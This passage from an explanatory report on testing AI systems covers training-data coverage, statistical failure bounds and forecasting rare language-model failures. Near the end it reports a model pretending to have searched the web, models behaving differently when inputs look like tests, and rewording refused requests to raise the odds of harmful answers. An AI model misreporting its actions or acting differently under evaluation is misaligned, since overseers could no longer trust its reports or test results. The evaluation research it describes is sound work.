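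| | Common in use | Rare in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Densely trained | Trucks in the open on desert roads at midday | Tanks in parade formation, which the developer filmed at length on its own range |
| Thinly trained | Dusk traffic on the smuggling route that the unit watches every evening | Trucks under netting on snow at dusk |

The dusk route is the most urgent of these to test. Suppose the unit flies 10,000 missions a year, of which 7,000 are in conditions like the desert roads, 2,500 on the dusk route, 400 in conditions like the parade and 100 in conditions like the snow. If the detector fails on 2% of missions in densely trained conditions and 10% in thinly trained ones, it fails on 408 missions a year, 250 of them on the dusk route.

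The failure rate at dusk is also much less certain than the rate at midday, because the developer's test data probably came from the same flights as its training data. If the true rate at dusk is 2%, the unit will see 50 failures a year, and if it is 30%, it will see 750. The same range of rates for netted trucks on snow changes the yearly total by only 28 failures.

A developer who collects training data from actual use will seldom have too few examples of a common condition. The problem arises mostly when the system moves to a new place, customer or camera, or when the developer gathered data wherever it was convenient. Face recognition is a well-known case. *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, part of the documentation for the DataEval toolkit for checking training data, cites 2019 work by Merler and colleagues in which some demographic groups were under-represented. Overall accuracy did not reveal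 the resulting gaps in performance between groups.

The consequences of a failure matter as well as its frequency. A failure over snow that leads to a strike on a civilian lorry may matter more than hundreds of missed trucks at dusk. Where failures have similar consequences, the dusk route should come first. It is also the easiest gap to fill, because the unit records new footage there every evening.

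### Measuring how thin a region is

Kernel density estimation places a small hill on every training example and adds up the hills:

f(x) = (1 / (n × hᵈ)) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Here x is the condition of interest, the xᵢ are the n training examples, d is the number of factors, K is the shape of the hill (usually a bell curve) and h is its width. Testers have to choose h, and their choice can reverse the ranking of thin regions. Suppose the detector's training footage comes from four altitudes: 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 3,000 metres. With a bell curve and h = 200 metres, the estimated density at 2,000 metres is less than a thousandth of the density at 3,000 metres, and testers would flag a gap. With h = 800 metres, the estimated density is higher at 2,000 metres than at 3,000, even though the developer filmed at 3,000 and never at 2,000.

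Another approach is to measure the distance from a condition to its nearest training examples. DataEval's *Coverage* counts an image as uncovered if the dataset contains too few similar ones (fewer than 20 by default). Its default mode sets the similarity radius so that 1% of the images count as uncovered. Because this mode flags 1% of any dataset, regardless of quality, it can help testers decide which images to inspect but not whether they have enough. Searching within the training set also can't reveal a condition that is missing from it altogether. To find one, testers have to measure distances from images of the intended mission to the training images.

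Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. If two random points have d independent coordinates, each normally distributed with variance 1, the squared distance between them averages 2d and has a standard deviation of √(8d), so the distance typically varies by about 1/√(2d) of its average. That is 20% for twelve factors, which makes near examples easy to tell from far ones, but only 0.7% for the 10,000 pixels of a small picture, where the nearest training example is hardly closer than an average one. Kernel density estimation becomes unreliable in fewer dimensions, because a box that spans a tenth of the range of each of twelve factors contains only a trillionth of evenly spread data.

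Real pictures are much more structured than random noise, which reduces the problem. Engineers also usually measure distance in an embedding, the shorter list of numbers a neural network uses to represent a picture. The result then depends on which pictures the network represents similarly. If it places dusk frames close to midday frames because both contain trucks, testers will see no gap at dusk.

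#### Set-difference coverage

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure that needs no distances. Ordinary t-way coverage compares a dataset with all possible combinations of values. Set-difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC) compares it with another dataset:

SDCCᵗ(T \ S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

Sᵗ is the set of t-way combinations in the source data, which the model was trained on. Tᵗ is the corresponding set for the target data, which comes from where people will use the model. Tᵗ \ Sᵗ contains the combinations that appear in the target but not in the source. The measure is 0 if every combination in the target also appears in the source and 1 if none does.

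Suppose the detector trains on four frames and the mission produces two:

| Dataset | Light | Ground | Trucks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Midday | Desert | In the open |
| Training | Midday | Desert | Netted |
| Training | Midday | Snow | In the open |
| Training | Dusk | Desert | In the open |
| Mission | Dusk | Snow | In the open |
| Mission | Dusk | Desert | Netted |

The mission frames contain six pairs of values. Four also occur in the training frames, but dusk with snow and dusk with netting do not, so SDCC² = 2/6 = 0.33. A tester who checked one factor at a time would find no gap, because the training frames include dusk, snow and netting.

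The measure does not account for frequency. If the developer adds a single frame of an open truck on snow at dusk, SDCC² falls to 1/6, although a model rarely learns a condition from one frame.

A metadata check also depends on which metadata somebody recorded. DataEval gives the example of a dataset with plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches. If nobody recorded the background, a metadata check will miss the gap. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that seem to be inside the design domain only because its description lacks a parameter. For the vehicle detector, a frame shot through a dirty lens is an example. Distances between images are more likely to expose such gaps.

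### Aircraft in Southern and Northern California

Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), in *ATTL*, applied set-difference coverage to 32,000 satellite pictures of California, each 20 by 20 pixels. A quarter of the pictures contain an aircraft. The team trained a neural network on 21,151 pictures from the south of the state to classify whether a picture contained an aircraft. Its accuracy was 98% on southern pictures held back for validation but 92.19% on 10,849 pictures from the north, so the error rate roughly quadrupled. Training on the northern pictures and testing on the southern ones produced no such drop, even though the northern set is only half the size.

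The pictures came with no metadata except location, so the team calculated twelve features from the pixels: the mean and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and luminance. It sorted each feature into three bins. Pairing every bin with "aircraft" or "no aircraft" gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. The northern pictures contain 67 of these and the southern ones 60, with 59 in common, so

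SDCC²(North \ South) = 8/67 = 0.12

SDCC²(South \ North) = 1/60 = 0.02

The southern dataset was larger than the northern one but less varied. The north had eight combinations that were missing from the southern training data, while the south had only one that was missing from the northern training data.

This is suggestive, but it comes from one pair of regions, and a random guess would have picked the harder direction half the time. The colour features may also be proxies for something else that differs between the regions, such as vegetation or haze.

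The team then used the gaps to choose northern pictures to add to the training set. It listed combinations of three to five features that appeared only in the north, added every northern picture containing one, and retrained. For comparison, it added the same number of northern pictures at random. These are averages over three training runs:

| Northern pictures added | Accuracy when chosen by gaps | Accuracy when chosen at random |
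| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 94.22% | 94.12% |
| 240 | 95.14% | 94.41% |
| 395 | 96.47% | 94.90% |
| 758 | 96.49% | 95.36% |
| 879 | 97.08% | 96.15% |

By this measure, 395 targeted pictures helped more than 879 random ones. But some of the advantage may come from the scoring. When the team added a picture to the training set, they removed it from the test set. The networks trained with targeted pictures were therefore never tested on the pictures that were supposed to be hardest, while the networks trained with random pictures were still tested on most of them.

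A rough calculation of how much this could matter assumes that both kinds of network were equally accurate on all the other pictures. With 879 pictures added, the difference would disappear if the randomly retrained networks got about 14% of the targeted pictures wrong, which is quite possible. With 395 added, they would have to get about 47% wrong, which is close to guessing and harder to believe. Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge that the test sets differ and suggest keeping some of the hard pictures for future testing.

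### Withholding conditions on purpose

Two regions differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that the missing combinations caused the errors. Lanus and Freeman describe a better experiment, in which researchers deliberately removed combinations from the training data. The researchers used *RarePlanes*, a dataset of real and computer-generated satellite images of aircraft (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2021).

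The researchers changed only the withheld combination from one model to the next, keeping the training set size, architecture and training settings the same. They tested each model on a set that contained all the combinations, so they could compare its results on images with and without the combination withheld from its training.

A 2024 presentation with the same title as the 2022 paper on rotated digits, *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, gives the p-values. Each is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if withholding had no effect:

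| Type of metadata | Share of detections that were correct | Share of aircraft found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terrain type | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Camera's maximum angle from vertical | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

Making ten comparisons raises the odds that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by chance, so a common correction is to divide that threshold by ten. At 0.005, terrain and hour of day still have a clear effect on both measures, but resolution and season do not. The p-values indicate the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect, so a tester can't use them to work out how many aircraft a model would miss over unfamiliar terrain.

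Even so, the experiment is good evidence that equally empty regions can differ in importance. Before sending this model somewhere new, a tester should worry more about missing terrain than missing camera angles.

*AVOIDDS* (2023), a study of cameras that help aircraft avoid each other, also found partial generalisation. A model trained without some conditions performed worse than the baseline in every category, but it still detected aircraft in those conditions.

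### Squad X

In war, an opponent can choose conditions missing from the training data. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, saw this in its Squad X programme, which developed sensors to warn infantry squads of people approaching. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh, DARPA challenged them to touch the robot carrying the sensor without being detected. All eight Marines got past the system. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way. Another crept up behind a stripped fir tree he was carrying.

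The story comes from Phil Root, a DARPA official, and is retold in Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Root's account includes no detection rate for Marines who simply walked up, so it's unclear how well the system worked in the conditions it had trained on. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and it is an even weaker guide to the systems of 2026. The box and the tree also hid the Marines from view, which would make detection harder for any camera. The somersaults are better evidence of a training gap, because a somersaulting Marine is in plain sight but moves in a way the training data didn't include.

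The trial also shows why military testers should treat a thinly trained condition as common if an enemy can easily create it, even if it is rare in ordinary service. Almost nobody somersaults towards a sentry in ordinary service, so a tester would have classed that condition as thinly trained and rare. But the Marines needed only a day to work out how to beat the system, and once they found that somersaulting worked, it could have become the standard approach.

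### Does error rise as training data become scarcer?

The advice to test thin regions first assumes that models fail more often there. The 2022 paper *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* supports this with an experiment on rotated digits. It divided the rotated images into those containing at least one pair of values absent from the upright training images and those containing none. With a rotation of 15 degrees, the classifier got 81% of the first group right and 96% of the second. At 45 degrees, the figures were 18% and 49%, so the classifier also got about half of the images with no new pairs wrong.

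But only 161 of the 10,000 images at 15 degrees had a pair missing from training. A tester who checked only those images would have found errors at nearly five times the rate, but missed more than nine-tenths of all the errors.

SDCC for the whole dataset was much less useful. Accuracy collapsed at rotations of 15 degrees and above, but the share of value pairs in the rotated images that were missing from training stayed between 5% and 10%. The researchers reported a correlation with the opposite difference, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images. That is an odd measure for testers to rely on, because it reflects what the new environment lacks rather than what the model never saw.

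Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, calculated this opposite difference separately for the test examples that a classifier got right and those it got wrong, using six public datasets on subjects from wine to breast cancer. They took a larger gap between the two results as a sign that coverage anticipates error. They found a gap in almost every case, though its size varied a lot between datasets. Describing the examples with features learned to separate the classes widened the gap in 10 of 18 comparisons, made no difference in five and narrowed it in three.

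Sample size could explain at least part of the gap. A small set of examples leaves out more of the training combinations than a large set, whatever it contains. In the wine data, each test set has about 36 wines, and the most accurate of the three classifiers gets about five wrong, too few to contain many combinations. Cody and Freeman also report that the gap grew with accuracy. Sample size alone would produce that pattern, since a more accurate classifier makes fewer errors.

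In a later pilot study, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied how unevenly combinations of features appeared in a training set and observed the effect on several classical learning algorithms. Uneven data sometimes reduced performance and sometimes improved it. Standard methods for ranking feature importance did not predict which would happen, and adding data did not always help.

The evidence is stronger for large models trained on pictures and text. HackerNoon's *How Dataset Diversity Impacts AI Model Performance*, a repost of a research paper, reports that the frequency of a concept in the training data predicts how well a model handles it. This held across prompting methods and for models that generate images. The relationship is roughly logarithmic, so performance improves by about the same amount each time the number of examples grows tenfold. A tester can expect about as large a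 difference between concepts with 10 and 1,000 training examples as between concepts with 10,000 and a million. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement on the leading commercial models because the developers don't publish the training data.

### When to follow the advice

Sparse training data are a good reason to test a region first, but regions with plentiful data need testing too. Learned models can fail intermittently well inside the envelope, and plentiful data can teach a model the wrong thing. DataEval warns that human annotators may disagree more at some times of day, or about small objects, and that the model then learns their labelling habits. If annotators labelled 100,000 midday frames carelessly, the detector may fail at midday, and measuring data density will not reveal the cause.

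Edges are worth testing for a different, mostly physical reason. In *AVOIDDS*, both models did worse as the other aircraft got farther away. Both also found the Boeing 737-800 easiest to detect, although the training data were evenly divided between it and two smaller aircraft. A distant or small aircraft covers few pixels, and more training can't restore detail that the camera never captured. Engineers can often predict where a physical limit like this will be and confirm it with a few tests, but they have no theory that predicts gaps in what the model learned.

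A thinly trained region can also be harmless, as the missing camera angles apparently were. Some vision models can provably handle unseen combinations if they represent colour and shape separately, which is a theoretical reason to expect more such cases. A few test runs may be enough to show that the model works in such a region, and the testers can then test elsewhere.

The choice of features needs the most care. The 2024 presentation describes a classifier meant to distinguish huskies from wolves that instead detected snow, because the training pictures contained too few huskies in snow and wolves in towns. A developer who counted only huskies and wolves could have had thousands of each and seen no gap. Withholding experiments can identify the features that matter, but they require retraining the model many times, which is impractical for very large models.

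Testers can also use the model's own uncertainty to choose test points. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) chose which examples to label next by scoring each candidate on the combinations of values it contained that the labelled data lacked. They counted everything from single values to six-way combinations, weighting each t-way combination by 1/t. Their most successful version multiplied this score by the model's uncertainty about the example. It performed best in six trials, while the leading conventional method, which picks examples that several models disagree about, performed best in seven. The study concerned labelling rather than testing, but a tester could rank candidate test points in the same way.

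All of this requires testers to know what is in the training data, and often they don't. A company may treat its data as a trade secret, and an army may classify its footage. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends data cards, in which developers summarise where the training data came from and how they processed it. But a card that lists "desert and urban footage, 2021 to 2024" would not show that the data included no netted trucks at dusk.

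The 2024 presentation proposes adding coverage of combinations, and the gaps in it, to these cards. Its example is a model trained in the desert and a coming mission in the Arctic. The commander can use the model if its data cover the Arctic conditions well enough, or choose another model with better coverage. Otherwise, people can supervise the model more closely in the gaps while engineers collect or simulate the missing data and retrain it. For a detector with twelve four-level factors, the developer could provide the count for every pair of values as a list of 1,056 numbers, without sharing any images.

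## What a sample of tests can show about the failure rate

The counting argument matters most to testers who want to know how a system behaves in each condition. Often they only need to know how frequently it will fail in service, which they can estimate without trying most conditions. They draw test conditions at random, each with the same probability it has of occurring in use, and count the failures. The result bounds the failure rate however many conditions there are. This is the best reply to the claim that nobody can adequately test an AI-enabled system, and it is correct if its assumptions hold.

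### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the system fails on a randomly chosen mission with probability p. It then has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests. Testers who saw no failures can reject any p that would have given them less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The largest p they can't reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the 95% upper limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

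| Failure rate to show | Clean tests needed | One live run an hour | A million simulated runs a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 12 days | 26 seconds |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 months | 4 minutes |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 340 years | 3 days |
| Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 8 years |

The number of tests needed does not depend on how many combinations of conditions a system can face. A detector with 16.8 million combinations and a military system with 10¹⁸ both need 2,995 tests without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a thousand.

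The 95% confidence level limits how often the procedure gives a wrong answer. A system that fails once in a thousand missions still has a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. If a developer submits twenty such versions, one after another, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

Demanding a perfect record also rejects many good systems. One that fails once in 2,000 missions is twice as good as required, but it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests. Testers can allow for some failures if they run more tests: about 4,740 for one failure, or 6,300 for two. To choose the number in advance, they can use a formula from Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*:

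n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the rate the testers expect. They choose α, the risk of rejecting a system whose failure rate is p, and β, the risk of accepting one whose failure rate is p₀. The z values come from the normal distribution and equal 1.645 for a 5% risk. With p₀ at one in 1,000, p at one in 2,000 and both risks at 5%, the formula gives about 31,500 tests, and the system passes if it fails no more than about 22 of them. Limiting the risk of rejecting a good system therefore takes about ten times as many tests as the zero-failure bound requires.

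### What the bound assumes

The most demanding assumption is that testers know the operational profile, though they can tolerate some error in it. If no condition is more than three times as common in service as in the tests, the true failure rate is at most three times the bound. But if the tests left out a condition, the bound does not limit the failure rate under that condition.

The runs must also be independent. Suppose the vehicle detector passes on 3,000 frames from 30 flights. If all the frames from one flight tend to pass or fail together, because they share the same weather and terrain, the team has closer to 30 tests than 3,000. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

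Third, the system must stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that fixing a fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the software. In their view, the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Retraining a learned model can change its behaviour everywhere, so a cautious tester would start the count again.

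Finally, the oracle must catch the failures. If it catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles.

Agents make the assumptions harder to meet. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines certificates that bound the probability that an agent will complete a multi-step task, possibly a dangerous one, within a given number of attempts. It warns that these certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and that changing the assumptions can substantially change the certified number of attempts.

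### Sampling in proportion to use

Wiesbrock, who works for the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, shows with a small example how much the profile matters. A classifier gets 95% of cat pictures right and 85% of dog pictures. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock supposes that people will use the system, there are about four cats for every three dogs, so its accuracy in use is

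(4/7) × 95% + (3/7) × 85% = 90.7%

Both testers measured correctly, and either could have got the right figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their actual frequencies. But they would have needed to know those frequencies and to have recorded which animal each picture showed.

For a complicated ODD, Wiesbrock proposes writing the profile down as a "probabilistically extended ontology". An ontology is a structured description of the things that can occur, their properties and how they relate. His main example is a driverless train, whose ontology covers the weather, the track, signals, roads and other traffic. Engineers divide each property into classes, such as strong, moderate or weak wind. They treat each combination of classes as an abstract test case and give it a probability. For example, if three-sevenths of the animals are dogs and a third of dogs are black, a black dog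 has a probability of one-seventh.

Nobody could fill in the probabilities of all the combinations by hand. Wiesbrock therefore asks only for the frequency of each class on its own and a few functions that describe dependencies, such as the effect of season on temperature. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Testers can draw combinations at random and choose concrete values within each class, or use the probabilities to reweight results they already have.

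The dependencies between conditions need the most scrutiny. If 10% of the vehicle detector's missions take place at dusk and 10% over snow, the share at dusk over snow could be anything from zero to 10%. It is 1% if the two are unrelated, but could be close to 10% for a unit that patrols a mountain pass every winter evening. A tester who can sample real missions from flight logs avoids this problem, because the logs already contain the right combinations. The written model is more useful for a system that has no history of use.

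Wiesbrock also says that engineers should keep dividing classes until the failure rate is probably uniform within each. He concedes that this can hardly be done systematically, but argues that an approximate profile is still better than none. He reports that even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial test selection in his earlier experiments.

The opposing view, which Stefani and colleagues applied to aircraft collision avoidance, is that testers must cover every relevant cell of the grid, however unlikely. The reason is that a random sample tends to miss rare conditions. A system that always crashes the aircraft in a condition that arises once in 10,000 missions could still meet a limit of one failure per 1,000 missions. Wiesbrock is right that a full grid gives no failure rate, since it contains as many tests of the rarest cell as of the most common. But he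 also wants test sets to be complete, so the two views are closer than they seem. Developers who have to choose between them should do so by how much harm a single failure could cause. Representative sampling suits a detector whose misses are tolerable if they are infrequent, while a system that can kill people in a rare condition should also be tested in that condition.

### Very low failure rates

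Sampling becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low. In the classic analysis, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a flight system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. If failures arrive at a constant rate, a system that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before failing. Testing one copy would therefore take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

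Butler and Finelli also examined whether reliability growth models could shorten testing. These models extrapolate the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers find and remove bugs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. Extrapolating this trend suggests that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement. At ten inputs a second, finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

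They identified one theoretical exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the test takes only 1.3 years. They doubted this would help much in practice, because slow systems usually need more computing time per input and testers must also check each answer.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should believe after watching it run. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, they calculate the probability that it will run for another t hours as

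R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Without strong prior evidence of reliability, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but a 95% chance of running only another 53. Establishing an even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours requires first observing 10⁹ such hours. Strong prior evidence would reduce the testing needed, but Littlewood and Strigini found that evidence from good development practices or earlier products supported only modest claims. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

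The requirement is reasonable, because even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at its strictest safety level, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

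A simulator that completes a million missions a day could run three billion in eight years, and a thousand such simulators could do it in three days. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that fast simulation makes very long tests feasible, but argued that the main doubts then concern the simulator and the oracle. If there is even a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something that causes failures in flight, three billion clean runs can't justify near-certainty that the failure rate is below one in a billion.

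They also rejected a view that others had attributed to them, that statistical testing has a fixed numerical limit. Its limit depends on the system, the claim and the budget. A vehicle detector that misses one truck in a hundred may be very useful, and an ordinary test programme can measure that rate.

### Miles of driving

Driverless cars fall between these cases. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated that the cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so test driving could not prove the cars safe before release.

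The formulas above give figures of the same size. American roads had about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. A fleet would need to drive 3 / (1.1 × 10⁻⁸), or about 270 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Showing that the rate is lower takes many more miles. If each mile counts as a test and both risks are set at 5%, Wiesbrock's formula gives 22 billion miles for a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers, and about 380 billion for one that is 5% safer.

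Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, objected that crashes might be a better measure than deaths. He estimated from RAND's graph that measuring crashes would require a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal. This is reasonable, but it assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of minor and severe crashes as human drivers. A car that avoids small collisions in traffic but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at speed could have a low crash rate and still have a high death rate.

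Fleets have since reached the lower end of RAND's range, largely by carrying passengers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver, a hundred times Bishop's figure. The same year, the company's researchers reported far fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million of these miles than they would have expected from human drivers in the same areas. The evidence on deaths was much weaker. Even with no deaths in 100 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

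The crash record is good evidence about Waymo's taxis in the places they serve. It is weaker evidence about snowy rural roads, which made up little or none of the profile. The miles also combine many versions of the software. Kalra and Paddock were right that developers couldn't gather this evidence before release. It became available because regulators let the cars carry passengers before developers had it.

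### Rare failures of language models

Developers of language models often have a better operational profile than other testers, because they hold records of real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these records. The researchers take conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release.

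The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction 84% of the time. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall as the method did.

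Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The actual figure was 35.2, a 21-fold error and the largest for that model. The main cause was a difference between the simulated environment and the real one, rather than too small a sample. Without that difference, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A confidence interval based on the number of conversations would not have revealed the problem, because it covers only random sampling error.

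Realistic conversations are also less likely to look like tests, which matters because a model may behave differently when its input looks like one. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployment was much closer to the rate for real conversations.

The profile still has gaps, because the study excluded business customers, software developers' direct access to the models and conversations with attached files. Usage also changes over time. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this.

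Random sampling also measures very rare events poorly. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. The chance is about 10%. Yet at a billion conversations a day, that failure would occur about 100 times. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which direct sampling preserves how common each behaviour is but measures rare behaviours less precisely.

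#### Extrapolating from near-failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, try to get more information from each test by measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure. A model's answers to the same query vary, so even a query whose first few answers are harmless has some probability p of producing a harmful one. Testers can estimate p by asking repeatedly, or use the model's output probabilities to calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer.

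Jones and colleagues convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

so the riskiest queries should fall on a straight line. Testers fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to queries rarer than any in the sample.

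Suppose a sample of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table:

| How rare the query is | Probability of a harmful answer | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% (10⁻⁶) | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% (10⁻⁴) | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% (10⁻²·⁶⁷) | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% (10⁻¹·⁷⁸) | Forecast |

A straight line in ψ means the exponent shrinks by the same proportion at every step, here by a third. The riskiest query in a deployment of 100,000 should therefore produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, compared with about once in 10,000 tries for the riskiest query in the sample.

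The researchers tested the method on queries that another model had written to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That share was 72% in their broader results on the riskiest query, which included samples as small as 100. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

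This improves on counting failures, since the sample may contain none. But a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, and most of the tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence rather than any harmful answer. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. They also assumed that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the sample, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies.

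Later tests of the method have had mixed results. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it on real user prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They explain that the method works only if the line stays straight beyond the sample and the sample includes the kinds of query that turn out to be riskiest. If one kind makes up one query in 50,000, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the line will describe only the other kinds, as would a response surface.

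Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the line fits better. One version of this training, designed to change the model as little as possible, cut the forecast's squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it's unclear how well this would work on a leading commercial model.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They developed a more efficient way to estimate each query's risk, then used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was favourable because the set consisted of 309 harmful requests, each in 25 wordings, and the researchers divided it at random. Nearly every query in the second group was therefore a rewording of one in the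 first, which would not be true of a new kind of query in service.

### Where, how badly and for whom

An accurate overall failure rate can hide an unacceptable rate for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a train that must fail to detect no more than one in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people but two in 100 million dark-skinned people. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost at the limit, even though the system is twice as dangerous as allowed for half the population. He proposes requiring the same limit for each group and testing each one separately.

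Testing each group separately is practical for a few groups. For the vehicle detector, showing a failure rate below one in a thousand at each of four light levels takes 4 × 2,995 = 11,980 tests without a failure. Doing so for each of its 16.8 million combinations takes 50 billion tests, or 138 years on the simulator. Sampling removes the need to test every combination only if testers accept an average failure rate.

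A simple failure rate ignores severity because it counts every failure equally. Suppose the detector misses a truck on one mission in 100, and on one mission in 5,000 it labels a bus full of civilians as an armoured vehicle. If the second error is 10,000 times as harmful, it accounts for over 99% of the expected harm. Yet there is a 55% chance that it would never occur in 2,995 tests. Testers can set a separate limit for the worst errors, but showing that a system meets that limit usually takes the largest samples.

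A failure rate estimated from tests also means little against an adversary who, like the Marines in the Squad X trial, seeks out the conditions in which the system fails. The system then faces a different mix of conditions from the one in the tests.

Doing this to a language model may only require rephrasing a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had about a one in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one of the original requests. The riskiest of 25 rewordings raised that chance to 28%. Someone who keeps rephrasing a refused request could find that wording in an afternoon, even if ordinary users would rarely type it.

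## How to divide a limited test budget

A test team has to decide what its results are for before it decides where to test. To estimate how often the vehicle detector will fail in service, the team needs plenty of ordinary missions. To find failures that engineers can fix, it should fly where it expects the detector to fail. To tell drone crews in which conditions they can trust the detector, it should test on both sides of the altitude at which the detector stops working.

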